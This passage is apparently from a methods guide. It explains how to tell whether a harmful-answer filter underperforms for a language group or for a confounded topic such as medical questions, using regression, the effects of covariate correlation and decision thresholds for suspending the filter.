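A group may do badly because of something else its members have in common. In the earlier example, a filter seemed to work less well in Yoruba only because the Yoruba prompts covered different topics. Suppose a filter lowers the rate of harmful answers by 12 points on general questions and raises it by 3 points on medical ones, whatever the language. If 20% of English prompts and 80% of prompts in language L are medical, the filter lowers the overall rate by 9 points in English and doesn't change it in language L.

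If those shares match real use, the filter does fail to protect speakers of language L, so the finding is a valid reason to act. But translating the filter's instructions would not help, because the fault is in how it handles medical questions. The filter also fails English speakers who ask medical questions, and they can't be identified by comparing languages alone.

With paired records, an analyst can separate the two explanations by including both characteristics in one regression:

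d_i = α + β₁ × (language L) + β₂ × (medical) + noise

In this example, β₁ is zero and β₂ is +15. If the records come from several evaluations, each evaluation needs its own α. Adding the product of the two characteristics would test whether medical questions in language L are worse than either characteristic predicts.

*Use of multiple covariates in assessing treatment-effect modifiers* (Godolphin, Marlin and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulated set of five trials to show how testing characteristics together can change the result. Two related characteristics each seemed to change the treatment's effect when tested alone, but only one interaction remained when both were in the same model. The paper also reviews 100 meta-analyses of individual patient data. When testing an interaction, 57 included no other characteristics, and only eight included another characteristic's interaction with the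 treatment. Panaro and colleagues describe a real example in multiple sclerosis, where treatment seems to work better in patients who are younger and in those who are less disabled. Younger patients also tend to be less disabled, so separate analyses by age and disability may be detecting the same effect.

Separating the effects of correlated characteristics takes more data. In the filter example, with equal numbers of prompts in the two languages, the correlation between language and topic is 0.6. Including both raises the variance of the estimate of β₁ by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.6²), or about 1.6. If every prompt in language L were medical and every English prompt general, no analysis could separate the effect of language from that of topic. A tester can prevent this by writing prompts on the same mix of topics in every language.

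### Choosing what to do

A developer has to act before the evidence is complete. Let P be the probability that the intervention harms the group, M the cost of missing a real harm and F the cost of a false alarm. Leaving the intervention in place has an expected cost of P × M, and suspending it for the group has an expected cost of (1 − P) × F. Suspending it is the better choice when

P > F/(F + M)

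If missing a harm is four times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should suspend the intervention when the probability of harm exceeds 20%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. For group L in evaluation B, the probability of harm is 90% without shrinkage and 21% with a τ of 5. Both estimates exceed 20%, so the developer should suspend the intervention at that threshold whichever one they use. At the 50% threshold, only the estimate without shrinkage leads to suspension, and this disagreement is a good reason to run more tests.

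The developer may also want to ignore trivial harms. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) describes draft FDA guidance that allows drug companies to define success as a high enough probability that a benefit exceeds a stated size. The same kind of rule works for harm. Requiring a harm of more than 3 points would lower the two probabilities for group L to 74% and 5%. The developer should therefore fix the smallest harm that matters, the threshold and the value of τ before seeing the results, and simulate how often the rule would lead to each kind of mistake.

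False alarms can also hurt users. If the filter prevents 8 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests in group L, suspending it without a replacement exposes the group to those 8 answers. A missed harm is likely to be much worse than a false alarm when the injury is severe or irreversible and the developer has another safeguard ready, but a false alarm may be worse when there is no other safeguard.

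In this table, "suspend" means returning the group to its previous safeguard. The figures are example effects on harmful answers, in percentage points.

| Evidence for the group | If a missed harm is much worse | If a false alarm is at least as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Clear harm: +6 (2 to 10) | Suspend and repair | Suspend and repair, but first confirm on new prompts if the group came from a search |
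| Possible harm: +6 (−3 to +15), or −2.7 after shrinkage | Suspend while testing new prompts | Keep while testing new prompts |
| Unclear: −1 (−7 to +5) | Test more before launch | Launch and continue testing |
| No meaningful effect: 0 (−1 to +1) | Add another safeguard | Add another safeguard, and switch this one off for the group if it blocks harmless requests |
| Smaller benefit than in other groups: −5 (−8 to −2) | Keep and improve | Keep and improve |
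| No results for the group | Test before launch | Launch to a small share of the group and measure the effect |
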